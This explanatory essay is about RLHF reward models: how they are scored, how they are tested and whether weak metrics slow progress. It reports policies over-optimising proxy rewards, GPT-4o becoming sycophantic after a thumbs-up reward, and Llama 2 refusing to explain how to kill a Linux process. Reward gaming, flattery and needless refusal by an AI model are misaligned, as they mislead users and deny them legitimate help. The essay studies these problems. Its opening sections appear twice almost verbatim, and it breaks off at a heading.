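# Which kind of reward model would most improve RLHF, and whether poor metrics hold the research back

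## What a reward model is and how one is tested

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare answers, a second model called the reward model learns from those comparisons to score any answer, and a training program then adjusts the language model to write higher-scoring answers. The language model being trained is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning for whatever chooses the next action. The method suits tasks such as conversation or summarising, where nobody can write down a formula for a good answer but most people can pick the better of two.

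Much later work copies OpenAI's version of RLHF. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company turned GPT-3, its large language model at the time, into InstructGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate sample answers to about 13,000 prompts. The fine-tuned model was the starting policy for RLHF proper.

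The InstructGPT team at OpenAI first collected preferences. For each of about 33,000 prompts, a contractor ranked between four and nine answers from the company's own models, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs of a better and a worse answer. The team then trained a reward model with 6 billion parameters to predict which answer in each pair the contractor had ranked higher. Finally, they trained the policy on another 31,000 prompts with no human involved. The policy answered the prompts, the reward model scored each answer, and an algorithm called PPO adjusted the policy to produce answers that scored higher. The team could then collect new comparisons on the improved policy's answers and repeat the process. Contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger.

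The raw material is noisy. Two of the contractors agreed on which answer was better only about 73 per cent of the time.

### From preferences to scores

Lambert gives a typical comparison in *Lecture 2* of a course on RLHF. The prompt asks for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. Answer A explains that air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones. Answer B mentions how light interacts with "the atmosphere and stuff". The annotator picks A but does not give either answer a score, so the reward model has to learn scores from choices like this one.

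The usual bridge is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It treats each answer as having a hidden strength, and treats a judge's choice as a noisy reading of the two strengths. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores, then

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose the reward model gives answer A a score of 1.5 and answer B a score of 0.5. The difference is 1, so the predicted probability that a judge prefers A is 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or about 73 per cent.

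Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice the annotator actually made:

loss = −log P(chosen preferred to rejected)

With the scores above, the loss is 0.31 if the annotator picked A. If the annotator picked B, the loss is −log 0.27, or 1.31, and the training step changes the scores much more, lowering A's and raising B's. Training consists of repeating this step over tens or hundreds of thousands of pairs. Lambert explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers usually build the reward model by taking an existing language model and adding one small layer, which converts the model's internal state at the end of the answer into a single number. This type of reward model is called a scalar reward model.

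The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so adding 10 to both, making them 11.5 and 10.5, leaves the probability at 73 per cent. A score of 1.5 therefore means nothing by itself, and Ouyang and colleagues had to set a zero point by shifting all scores so that the contractors' own sample answers averaged zero. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proved that the added amount can even differ from prompt to prompt without changing the implied preferences or the best attainable policy.

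Multiplying the scores does change the implied probability. Doubling them to 3.0 and 1.0 raises it to 88 per cent, while dividing them by ten, to 0.15 and 0.05, lowers it to 52 per cent. A scores higher than B in every case. Two reward models can therefore rank every answer identically and still differ a good deal in how far apart they place them. This difference matters for some uses of the scores but not others.

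### From scores to a trained policy

If the only aim were a high score, the policy would be free to drift into any odd corner of language that the reward model happens to overrate. The standard objective therefore includes a penalty:

maximise the average of r(prompt, answer) − β × KL(policy, reference)

Here KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from a reference model, normally the policy as it was before RLHF. It is calculated by taking the logarithm of the ratio of each answer's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model, then averaging over answers sampled from the policy. A KL of zero means that the two models behave identically. The number β sets how strongly the policy is penalized for moving away. Rafailov and colleagues say the penalty keeps the policy among the kinds of answer on which the reward model is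 accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring replies. The scale of the scores matters because doubling every score has the same effect as halving β.

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-N sampling, which doesn't train the policy. The policy generates N answers to a prompt, and the user keeps the one with the highest score. Only the order of the scores matters. The selection still moves behaviour away from the reference policy, by a KL divergence of log N − (N−1)/N, or about 1.8 for N = 16 and 5.9 for N = 1,000.

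Policy-gradient methods, the family that includes PPO, change the policy itself. They sample answers, compare each score with a baseline such as the average for that prompt, and make answers above the baseline more likely and answers below it less likely, in proportion to the gap. The size of the gaps therefore matters as well as the order of the scores. If the reward model gives nearly the same score to everything the policy is likely to write (called low reward variance), the scores barely change the policy.

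Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, with a larger adjustment when the policy currently ranks the pair wrongly. DPO scores each answer by the probability the policy gives it relative to the probability the reference model gives it.

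### When a higher score stops meaning a better answer

The developer wants good answers, but the training program optimises for a learned estimate of what annotators would prefer. If it optimises too hard, the scores diverge from the quality of the answers. In RLHF this is called over-optimisation, and it is an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure ceases to be a good measure once it becomes a target. Lambert distinguishes it from overfitting, with which it is easily confused. An overfitted model does well on its training examples and badly on new examples of the same task. An over-optimised policy gets higher scores on new prompts too, but those scores no longer track quality.

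By 2022 researchers had seen this happen many times. A team at Anthropic had split its preference data in half, trained a reward model on each half, and run reinforcement learning against only one of them. After roughly 150,000 training samples, further increases in that model's score no longer came with increases in the other's. But measuring the effect properly required people to judge answers at dozens of points along many training runs, which no one wanted to pay for.

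Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the expense of human labellers by using a reward model in their place. They took the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project and treated its scores as the truth. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. The team trained smaller "proxy" reward models on those labels, ranging from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and then optimised policies against the proxies alone. Since the gold model could score any answer at almost no cost, they could compare true quality (the gold score) with apparent quality (the proxy score) for as long as the optimisation ran. Many later experiments on reward models use this simulated ground truth. The gold model is usually much larger than the proxies. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate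 Overoptimization* (2023) explains that this gap in size imitates the real setting, where human preferences are too complex for a reward model to capture fully.

One of their test questions was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" When a proxy from the second-smallest class, with 12 million parameters, chose among 10 answers, it picked "A sponge", which the gold model also scored well (0.48). Given 100 answers, it picked a rambling sentence about a tornado. The proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, and the gold score fell to −0.34.

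## What a reward model is and how one is tested

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare answers, and a second model, called the reward model, learns from those comparisons to score any answer. A training program then adjusts the language model so that it writes higher-scoring answers. The language model being trained is called the policy, the reinforcement learning term for whatever chooses the next action. RLHF suits tasks such as conversation or summarising, where nobody can write down a formula for a good answer but most people can pick the better of two.

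Much later work copies a version of RLHF from OpenAI. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company turned GPT-3, its large language model at the time, into InstructGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate sample answers, using about 13,000 prompts. The fine-tuned model was the starting policy for RLHF proper.

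The InstructGPT team first collected preferences. For each of about 33,000 prompts, a contractor ranked between four and nine answers from OpenAI's own models, which gave between 6 and 36 pairs of a better and a worse answer. The team then trained a reward model with 6 billion parameters to predict which answer in each pair the contractor had ranked higher. Finally, they used the reward model to train the policy, the language model that answers prompts. The policy answered prompts from a further set of 31,000, the reward model scored each answer with no human involved, and an algorithm called PPO adjusted the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. The team could then collect new comparisons of the improved policy's answers and repeat the process. Contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred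 times larger.

The preference data is noisy. Two contractors comparing the same pair of answers agreed on which was better only about 73 per cent of the time.

### From preferences to scores

In *Lecture 2* of a course on RLHF, Lambert gives a typical comparison between two answers to a prompt for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. Answer A explains that air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones. Answer B mentions the way light interacts with "the atmosphere and stuff". The annotator picks A but doesn't score either answer, so the reward model has to infer scores from choices like this one.

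The usual bridge is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It treats each answer as having a hidden strength, and a judge's choice as a noisy reading of the two strengths. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores, then

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose the reward model scores answer A at 1.5 and answer B at 0.5. The difference is 1, and 1 / (1 + exp(−1)) is about 0.73, so the scores imply about a 73 per cent chance that a judge prefers A.

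Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice the annotator actually made:

loss = −log P(chosen preferred to rejected)

With the scores above, the loss is 0.31 if the annotator picked A. If the annotator picked B, the loss is −log 0.27, or 1.31, and the training step raises B's score and lowers A's, changing both much more than it would have if the annotator had picked A. Training consists of repeating this step over a large set of pairs. Lambert writes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers usually build a scalar reward model by taking an existing language model and adding one small layer that converts its internal state at the end of the answer into a single number.

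Only the difference between the scores enters the formula. Adding 10 to both, making them 11.5 and 10.5, leaves the probability at 73 per cent. A score of 1.5 therefore means nothing by itself, and Ouyang and colleagues had to set the zero point themselves by shifting all scores so that the contractors' own sample answers averaged zero. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proves that the added amount can even differ from prompt to prompt without changing the implied preferences or the best attainable policy.

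Multiplying the scores, however, does change the implied probability. Doubling them to 3.0 and 1.0 raises it to 88 per cent, while shrinking them to 0.15 and 0.05 lowers it to 52 per cent. A scores higher than B in both cases. So two reward models can rank every answer identically but differ a lot in how far apart they score them. Whether that matters depends on what the developer does with the scores.

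### From scores to a trained policy

If the only aim were a high score, the policy would be free to drift into any odd corner of language that the reward model happens to overrate. The standard objective therefore includes a penalty:

maximise the average of r(prompt, answer) − β × KL(policy, reference)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from a reference model, normally the policy before RLHF. It is the average, over the policy's own answers, of the logarithm of how many times likelier each answer is under the policy than under the reference model. A KL of zero means the two models behave identically. The number β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy among the kinds of answer on which the reward model is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring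 replies. The scale of the scores matters because doubling every score has the same effect as halving β.

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-N sampling, which requires no training of the policy. The policy writes N answers to a prompt, and the highest-scoring answer is kept, so only the order of the scores matters. The selection still moves behaviour away from the reference, by a KL of log N − (N−1)/N, which is about 1.8 for N = 16 and 5.9 for N = 1,000.

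Policy-gradient methods, including PPO, change the policy itself. They sample answers, compare each score with a baseline such as the average for that prompt, and make answers above the baseline more likely and those below it less likely, in proportion to the gap. The size of the gaps therefore matters as well as the order of the scores. If the reward model gives nearly the same score to everything the policy is likely to write (low reward variance), the scores barely change the policy.

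Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, and makes a larger adjustment when the policy currently ranks the pair incorrectly. The policy's probabilities relative to the reference model's serve as the scores.

### When a higher score stops meaning a better answer

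Developers want good answers, but RLHF trains the policy to score well on a reward model, which is a learned estimate of what annotators would prefer. With enough optimisation, higher scores stop meaning better answers. This is called over-optimisation, and it is an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure ceases to be a good measure once it becomes a target. It is easy to confuse with overfitting, but Lambert distinguishes the two. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task, whereas an over-optimised policy gets higher scores even on new prompts, though those scores no longer track quality.

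By 2022 researchers had seen this happen often. In one experiment that Lambert recounts, a team at Anthropic split its preference data in half, trained a reward model on each half, and ran reinforcement learning against only one of them. After roughly 150,000 training samples, further gains in that model's score no longer raised the other's. But measuring the effect carefully was expensive, because people had to judge answers at many points in many training runs.

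In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided the expense of human labelling by using a model instead. They took the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project and treated its scores as the truth. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. The team used those labels to train smaller "proxy" reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and then optimised policies against the proxies alone. Because the gold model could score any answer without human help, they could compare gold and proxy scores however long the optimisation ran. Many later experiments have reused this simulated ground truth. The gold model is generally much larger than the proxies, and *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that this difference in size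 imitates the real situation, in which human preferences are too complex for a reward model to capture fully.

One of the prompts was the riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. Choosing among 10 answers, a 12-million-parameter proxy picked "A sponge", which the gold model also liked (0.48). Given 100 answers, it switched to a rambling sentence about a tornado. The proxy score went from 0.23 to 0.90 and the gold score fell to −0.34. Single prompts zigzag, and with 30,000 answers this one recovered. Averaged over many prompts, the gold score followed a smooth curve. With d for the square root of the KL from the starting policy, the two fitted forms were

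best-of-N: gold score = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (a − b × log d)

The coefficient a sets how fast quality improves at first, and b sets how fast over-optimisation reduces that improvement. The best-of-N curve is a parabola that peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The reinforcement-learning curve also rises and falls, but more slowly, returning to its starting level at about 2.7 times the distance of its peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000 before extending the experiment to N = 60,000, where the formula still predicted the gold score well.

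Larger proxies had a smaller b, and the change was regular enough to predict the height of the peak from the size of the reward model. More preference data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly beat chance. A larger policy gained less from optimization against the proxy, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping the run early and did not raise the gold score at a given KL, though the team warned that this could depend heavily on their training settings. They attributed the eventual fall in gold score mainly to the policy producing outputs unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers are always better in that data, the proxy may learn to reward length without limit, and a policy optimized against it will produce answers that are too long.

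How the peak depends on the amount of preference data was unclear until *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. In its theory, the best achievable gain grows with the square root of log M or of the KL budget, whichever is smaller, where M is the number of comparisons. Taken at face value, this means that going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the best achievable gain by only about 40 per cent. A plain logarithm fitted the results for the smallest proxy almost as well, so the exact formula is less certain than the finding that growth is slow. The experiments also selected and reweighted answers rather than training a policy. The paper cites earlier work that found the same rise and fall in DPO-style training, so removing the separate reward model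 does not avoid the problem.

Gao and colleagues acknowledged that the gold model in their simulated method is another reward model and may share blind spots with the proxies. The method also relies on a gold score that developers don't have in practice. It leaves out any gap between what annotators mark as better and what people actually want, and that gap can be large. Lambert's *Lecture 9* gives the example of GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model that became excessively flattering after an update in April 2025. The update included a reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which overpowered the other rewards. Offline benchmarks looked good and users in trials preferred the new version, but OpenAI withdrew it three days after release.

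### Two ways to test a reward model

Developers can test a reward model directly or test the results of using it. Intrinsic metrics test it directly, without training a policy on it. The usual one is ranking accuracy, which *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) defines as the share of test items on which the reward model scores the preferred answer above every rejected one. The paper attributes the metric's popularity to its needing only preference labels, not access to the true reward. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues reported 72.4 per cent accuracy on the preferences of contractors whose labels the reward model was trained on and 69.6 per cent on those of other contractors, not far from the rate at which contractors agreed with each other. Random guessing would score 50 per cent on that test and 25 per cent on most of *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a public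 benchmark in which most items have one right answer among four.

Such a test takes little compute. RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts, so a scalar model scores somewhat over 7,000 answers, once each. But ranking accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, so multiplying or dividing them all by ten leaves it unchanged, even though a policy-gradient run might go quite differently.

Developers ultimately care about downstream performance, which is how good the policy is after training with the reward model, or how good the answers are that the reward model picks in best-of-N sampling. Measuring it by training a policy can take a lot of compute. Training the largest InstructGPT model with PPO took 60 petaflop/s-days, or 60 days on a machine doing a million billion operations a second, compared with 4.9 for the supervised stage before it. Someone must then judge the policy's answers. Each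 additional reward model needs its own policy training run, and the result may also depend on the starting policy and the training settings. Best-of-N sampling needs no policy training, but someone must still judge the answers, and it can require sampling many answers per prompt. Aouad and colleagues sampled 8,192 for every test prompt.

Gao and colleagues guessed that two proxy reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons would be equally robust to optimisation, regardless of their size or the amount of training data, and reported weak evidence for this. If this held in general, it would be easy to choose a reward model by comparing held-out losses. However, their proxies all shared one architecture and one labeller, so this was an easy test. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) still raised the question of whether a reward's robustness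 can be determined without running the reinforcement learning.

Besides scalar models, developers can now choose generative models that write out a verdict, often after some reasoning, as well as written rubrics and programs that check an answer directly. Nobody knows which of these would produce the best policy in RLHF. Is that because there is no low-compute metric that predicts the trained policy's quality?

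## The view that poor measurement holds progress back

Some researchers think poor measurement holds progress back because nobody can reliably build better reward models without a quick way to tell which ones are better. *The Alignment Ceiling* (Lambert and Calandra, 2023), a position paper with no experiments, gave an early version of this argument. It describes how an RLHF team trains a reward model until it predicts preferences well, trains a policy until the reward goes up, and then tests the policy on a set of chat evaluations. Each stage has its own metric, and the metrics need not move together, yet developers tend to treat a good result at one stage as a sign that the next will go well. Lambert and Calandra call this objective mismatch.

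### Objective mismatch

The term comes from model-based reinforcement learning, where a program learns to predict how its environment will respond to its actions and then plans with those predictions. The most accurate predictor doesn't always lead to the best plans, because its errors may be in the few situations that matter most. A robot's designers can find out when this has happened because the robot gets a true reward from its environment, but RLHF has no such reward to check against.

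A mismatch can arise between any two of the stages, such as reward-model training and policy training. Engineers usually read a rising reward as improvement, and they spend extra compute looking for stable runs in which it keeps rising. Lambert and Calandra argue that this makes a mismatch more likely. A score that is easy to raise may be easy to exploit, as with the small proxy that came to score a sentence about a tornado above "A sponge".

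They expect less trouble between policy training and final evaluation, though problems are easiest to see there because a team can plot evaluation scores against reward during a run. One of their examples is Meta's Llama 2 chat model, which refused to explain how to kill a Linux process (stop a program). They think reward models overvalue certain phrases, such as safety warnings, and that policies learn to produce these phrases whether or not they help the user. DPO closes one of the gaps because the policy is also the reward model, but it doesn't change how preference data is chosen or how the final model is evaluated.

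Measurement was weakest between reward-model training and the evaluation of the finished policy. Developers trained reward models to agree with held-out preference data, and their accuracy usually peaked between 60 and 75 per cent. Lambert and Calandra pointed out that nobody knew how high accuracy could go.

InstructGPT's reward model scored 72.4 per cent on its own contractors' labels, and two contractors agreed on about 73 per cent of pairs. These figures don't show how close the model was to the best possible score, because that depends on how the disagreement was spread across pairs. If, on every pair, 84 per cent of contractors would favour the same answer, two picked at random would agree 73 per cent of the time (0.84² + 0.16² ≈ 0.73). A perfect reward model, one that always sided with the majority, would then score 84 per cent, and InstructGPT's would be more than 11 points short.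 If contractors were instead unanimous on 46 per cent of pairs and evenly split on the rest, they would still agree 73 per cent of the time, but no reward model could be expected to score above 73 per cent, and InstructGPT's would be almost perfect.

Lambert and Calandra therefore wanted tests of other properties: consistency, robustness to attack, and calibration. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) gives some of the detail. A consistent reward model keeps its score steady when someone rewords an answer without changing its meaning. To test robustness, a developer searches for strings of text with unexpectedly high or low scores, since a policy might find the same strings during training. In a calibrated model, if the gap between two scores implies a 73 per cent chance that a judge prefers answer A, judges prefer A in about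 73 per cent of such cases, even on unfamiliar kinds of prompt. Ranking accuracy ignores the size of the gap, so it can't detect a calibration problem.

Very little of this testing had happened. In *Why reward models are key for alignment*, an early 2024 post on the newsletter Interconnects, Lambert fed an off-the-shelf reward model a sentence one word at a time. The model scored "I love to walk the dog, what do you like?" at 1.30 but the same sentence cut off after "do you" at 2.38, and Lambert could not explain why.

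Lambert, Gilbert and Zick also had a motive for testing reward models that had little to do with improving policies. They disliked the habit of calling a reward model good whenever the policy trained on it did well. They wanted developers to state which preferences a reward model should encode, so that outsiders could check whether it did, even if this reduced performance somewhat in the short term. A test built for that purpose need not predict the results of training.

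### The feedback loop

In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) argue more specifically that slow testing leaves reward models, and everything trained on them, worse than they could be. They accept that in principle only the trained policy matters, but checking it requires a separate training run and evaluation for each candidate reward model, so developers get through few iterations.

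In their own experiment, they trained the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model once for each reward model, using DPO on pairs of answers the reward model had picked. They then put the resulting policies on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models. Cost limited them to nine reward models. After six days and 12,190 votes, four of the nine policies were within four points of one another on the site's rating scale. The 95 per cent confidence intervals were nine or ten points either way, so even this expensive test left part of the ranking undecided.

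A rough calculation suggests that a cheap metric could be worth having even if it is often wrong. Assume that the quality of candidate reward models follows a bell curve. A developer who tests nine of them perfectly and keeps the best can expect one about 1.5 standard deviations above the average. A developer who ranks 100 of them on a cheap metric and keeps the top one can expect about 2.5 standard deviations multiplied by the metric's correlation with true quality. The two methods give equal results at a correlation of 0.6, and Frick and colleagues report 0.77 for their best metric. However, the calculation overstates the case for the cheap metric, because it ignores the cost of building 100 reward models and assumes that the correlation holds among the very best candidates, which are the ones a developer is choosing between.

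Full training runs are still a common way to check a reward model. *EnGRICH* (2026), which trains generative reward models with human critiques, compares four training conditions by training a policy for 100 steps under each, changing only the reward model. The benchmark *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) also checks its rankings against trained policies, but it uses a policy of only half a billion parameters, on the reasoning that improvements in a small policy are more clearly due to the reward model. Results from a policy this small may not carry over to large ones.

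### RewardBench

Before 2024, there was no shared test for reward models. Developers mostly used held-out portions of older preference datasets, such as Anthropic's data on helpfulness or OpenAI's on summaries. Wang (2025) explains in *Reward Model Evaluation in June 2025* that the best way to score well was to overfit to the training portion of the same dataset, which did not improve performance elsewhere. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) report in *RewardBench* that disagreement among annotators also limited accuracy on these datasets to 60 to 70 per cent. Several newer datasets had no test portion.

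The Allen Institute for AI built RewardBench to fill the gap. Each of its 2,985 items has a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. The team looked for pairs where the reason for the choice was subtle but verifiable, such as a bug or a factual error, so a good reward model should get nearly all of them right. The benchmark reports ranking accuracy, so random guessing scores 50 per cent.

The items fall into four sections:

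| Section | Items | Typical pair |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | A strong model's answer against a weak model's |
| Chat Hard | 456 | A correct answer against a fluent one to a slightly different question |
| Safety | 740 | A refusal against a harmful answer, or a helpful answer against a needless refusal |
| Reasoning | 1,431 | Working code or a correct solution against one with an error |

The code pairs cover six programming languages, and the two versions in a pair often differ by only one or two tokens. The older test sets make up a fifth section, which counts for half as much as the others in the overall score. Two of the strong scorers on that section, UltraRM-13b and PairRM, had been trained on the matching data, which fits Wang's account. But the Starling reward models were also among the top models, and they had not been trained on that data.

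The section scores were more revealing than the total. Lambert and colleagues found that UltraRM-13b scored the refusal higher on only 18 per cent of dangerous prompts, but scored the helpful answer higher on 95 per cent of harmless prompts that contained alarming words. Qwen1.5-14B-Chat had the opposite problem, favouring the refusal on 93 per cent of the dangerous prompts but the helpful answer on only 42 per cent of the harmless ones. Starling-RM-34B scored 97 per cent on Chat, but only 31 per cent on one set of trick questions in Chat Hard, far worse than guessing. Held-out accuracy alone would not have shown a developer which of these faults to fix.

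The benchmark was adopted quickly. The first paper covered more than 80 models, and the public leaderboard soon passed 100. In Interconnects' *RLHF roundup*, Lambert wrote that people at Apple, Google, Nvidia and several other companies had confirmed using it, and attributed this partly to simple code and a complete lack of competition. According to Wang, the best score rose from 86 per cent at the launch in March 2024 to over 95 per cent by that December.

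Some of that rise probably reflects flaws in the test. In the maths items, correct and incorrect answers were formatted differently, so a reward model could pick the right one from the formatting alone. GPT-4 labelled many of the items in Chat Hard, and reward models trained on GPT-4's judgements did better on those than on the items people had labelled. Wang guesses that only about 95 per cent of the benchmark's labels are correct. If so, gains above that level may come from learning the benchmark's mistakes.

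### What a useful metric has to do

To shorten the feedback loop, an intrinsic metric would have to take little enough compute to run many times during development. Lambert's textbook suggests a held-out test of 50 to 200 examples, small enough to use while adjusting training settings. A test that small is imprecise. With 200 examples, a reward model whose true accuracy is 75 per cent will usually score between 69 and 81 per cent. A test the size of RewardBench narrows the range to about a point and a half either way.

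The metric also has to be valid, meaning that it ranks reward models in roughly the same order as the policies trained with them. Lambert and colleagues released RewardBench without evidence of this, and called relating its scores to usefulness in RLHF "a crucial next step". In slides for its rival benchmark RMB, Fudan NLP Lab objected that reward models are used in training to reward good answers, which is a different task from picking the better of two. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, suspects that benchmarks predict training results poorly partly because they leave out calibration. Gehrmann includes RewardBench 2 in this criticism, which is a little unfair, because 102 of its 1,865 prompts test whether a reward model's scores differ more between right and wrong answers than among right answers.

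A public test with fixed items also becomes less useful as developers tune their models to it, even if nobody means to cheat. Malik and colleagues compared scores on the two versions of RewardBench. The scores matched less closely for other people's reward models than for ones they had trained themselves, which suggests that outside developers had been optimising for version 1. To counter this, they used mostly unpublished prompts. Frick and colleagues can collect new votes from Chatbot Arena when the old ones become outdated, but the rest of their benchmark comes from public problem sets with checkable answers, and Wang thinks a developer could overfit to the benchmark by training on those sets.

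Last, a metric should help developers decide what to fix, which requires comparing the right systems as well as choosing the right test items. Gehrmann describes a multilingual benchmark whose creators found that reward models struggled to judge difficult translations, and concluded that the task needed "more sophisticated mechanisms". They hadn't tried any of the specialised programs that researchers use to grade translations. Gehrmann ran one from 2022, with 550 million parameters. It scored 86 per cent on translations from English into Chinese, against 80 for GPT-4o, and 68 on translations into German, one point behind the best large model. It did much worse on translations into English. Still, a partial solution had existed for three years, and the benchmark's users had no way of knowing.

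Gehrmann also doubts that a general benchmark can serve everyone. A company's reward model encodes the company's rules on what its products should refuse, so two good reward models may differ for legitimate reasons. Lambert has heard that companies mostly test reward models on human judgements from the same domains as the models' training data. If that is right, the shortage of good tests may be worse in open research than inside the companies, which don't publish their results.

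### Better tests, but not better policies

Malik and colleagues write that tests of reward models have improved, but the models have not become correspondingly more useful in practice. If measurement were the obstacle, better tests should by now have produced better policies. Malik and colleagues add that simpler methods such as DPO reportedly do better in many cases, although their own best PPO run beat the comparable DPO model.

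One explanation is that the tests measured the wrong thing. In 2024 developers got a test that took little compute, and they quickly improved their scores on it, but those scores were a poor guide to training. Among top reward models, Frick and colleagues even found a negative correlation between RewardBench scores and the ratings of the trained policies. If so, the feedback-loop argument still holds, because it calls for a test that is valid as well as quick to run, and the field didn't yet have one.

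The other explanation is that measurement was never the main constraint. The *RLHF roundup* describes experiments on a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model that suggest this. DPO on Anthropic's older, noisier preference data raised the average evaluation score by 1.3 points. Switching to a newer dataset, UltraFeedback, gave the largest gain, adding 2.9 points, and replacing DPO with PPO on the same data added 1.2. Moving to a much larger reward model, with 70 billion parameters, then helped on some evaluations but not others. This is a single series on one model, but Malik and colleagues also found that PPO results levelled off once the reward model was reasonably good. Gehrmann offers a possible reason. If RLHF mainly changes how a model responds and adds little knowledge, even a perfect reward model can't supply knowledge the policy lacks.

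In 2023, Lambert and Calandra also named preference data as a bottleneck. High-quality data is expensive, and open researchers had only a handful of datasets, none of them shown to match the data used to train the best models. If data is the limit, a better test would mostly show that reward models trained on the same few datasets are about equally good.

This diagnosis is plausible and fits the results above at least as well as the measurement view does. But the two are hard to separate in practice, because a developer needs some test to know which data is good. Malik and colleagues used their benchmark to compare reward models trained on two preference datasets. One dataset helped more with safety and staying on topic, the other helped more with factual accuracy, and combining them gave the best average for every base model they tried. Lambert and Calandra likewise expected that testing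 reward models would be an indirect way to compare datasets. And if the best achievable gain grows as slowly with the number of comparisons as Aouad and colleagues found, buying more of the same data won't help much. Developers would need to know which comparisons to collect, and without a valid, inexpensive test they would have to train a policy on each dataset to find out.

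## The view that a reward model cannot be scored apart from the policy it trains

RewardBench gives each reward model one score, whatever policy a developer plans to train with it. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that no such score can be reliable. A reward model that trains one policy quickly may barely change another, and even one that ranks every answer correctly can be slow to improve a policy. If this is right, better test pairs won't fix the measurement problem, because the test also has to involve the policy. Malik and colleagues similarly found in practice that the best reward model depends on the training set-up and on whether it comes from the same model lineage as the policy.

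### Reward variance

Razin and colleagues build their argument on reward variance, which measures how widely a reward model's scores spread over the answers a given policy is likely to write. For one prompt,

reward variance = average of (score − m)² over answers sampled from the policy

where m is the policy's average score on that prompt. Another way to get the same number is to draw two answers from the policy, square the difference between their scores, average over many such draws and halve the result. Unlike ranking accuracy, variance depends on how far apart the scores are and on how often the policy writes each answer.

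Suppose a policy gives three answers to a prompt, each a third of the time. One reward model scores them −1, 0 and 1, and another scores them −0.1, 0 and 0.1. The two models rank the answers identically, but the variance of the scores is 2/3 for the first and 1/150 for the second, a hundredfold difference.

Low variance limits how much a policy-gradient update can change the policy. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, give a short proof that, for any prompt,

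size of the reward gradient ≤ √(reward variance) × C

The reward gradient is the change to the policy's parameters that would raise the average score fastest. C depends on the policy but not on the reward. In the example, the ceiling is ten times lower for the second reward model.

Wang and colleagues also measured these gradients while training language models to act over several turns, in tasks such as web navigation. They sorted the prompts into six equal groups by reward variance. The reward gradient grew steadily from the lowest group to the highest, while the gradient from the KL penalty and a bonus for varied answers stayed about the same. On low-variance prompts, therefore, most of the update came from terms unrelated to answer quality.

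Raw variances are not comparable between reward models, because the scale of the scores is largely arbitrary. Multiplying every score by c multiplies the variance by c². If one model's scores are exactly ten times another's, its variance is 100 times as large, and a developer could remove the difference by rescaling the scores.

Razin and colleagues therefore put all their reward models on one scale before comparing them. They sampled 10 answers from the starting policy to each of 500 prompts, then shifted and rescaled each model's 5,000 scores to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each model's total variance is then 1, and its reward variance, averaged over prompts, is roughly the share of that total that comes from differences between answers to the same prompt. The rest comes from differences between prompts, which are useless for training because the policy affects only the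 answers.

### Three theorems

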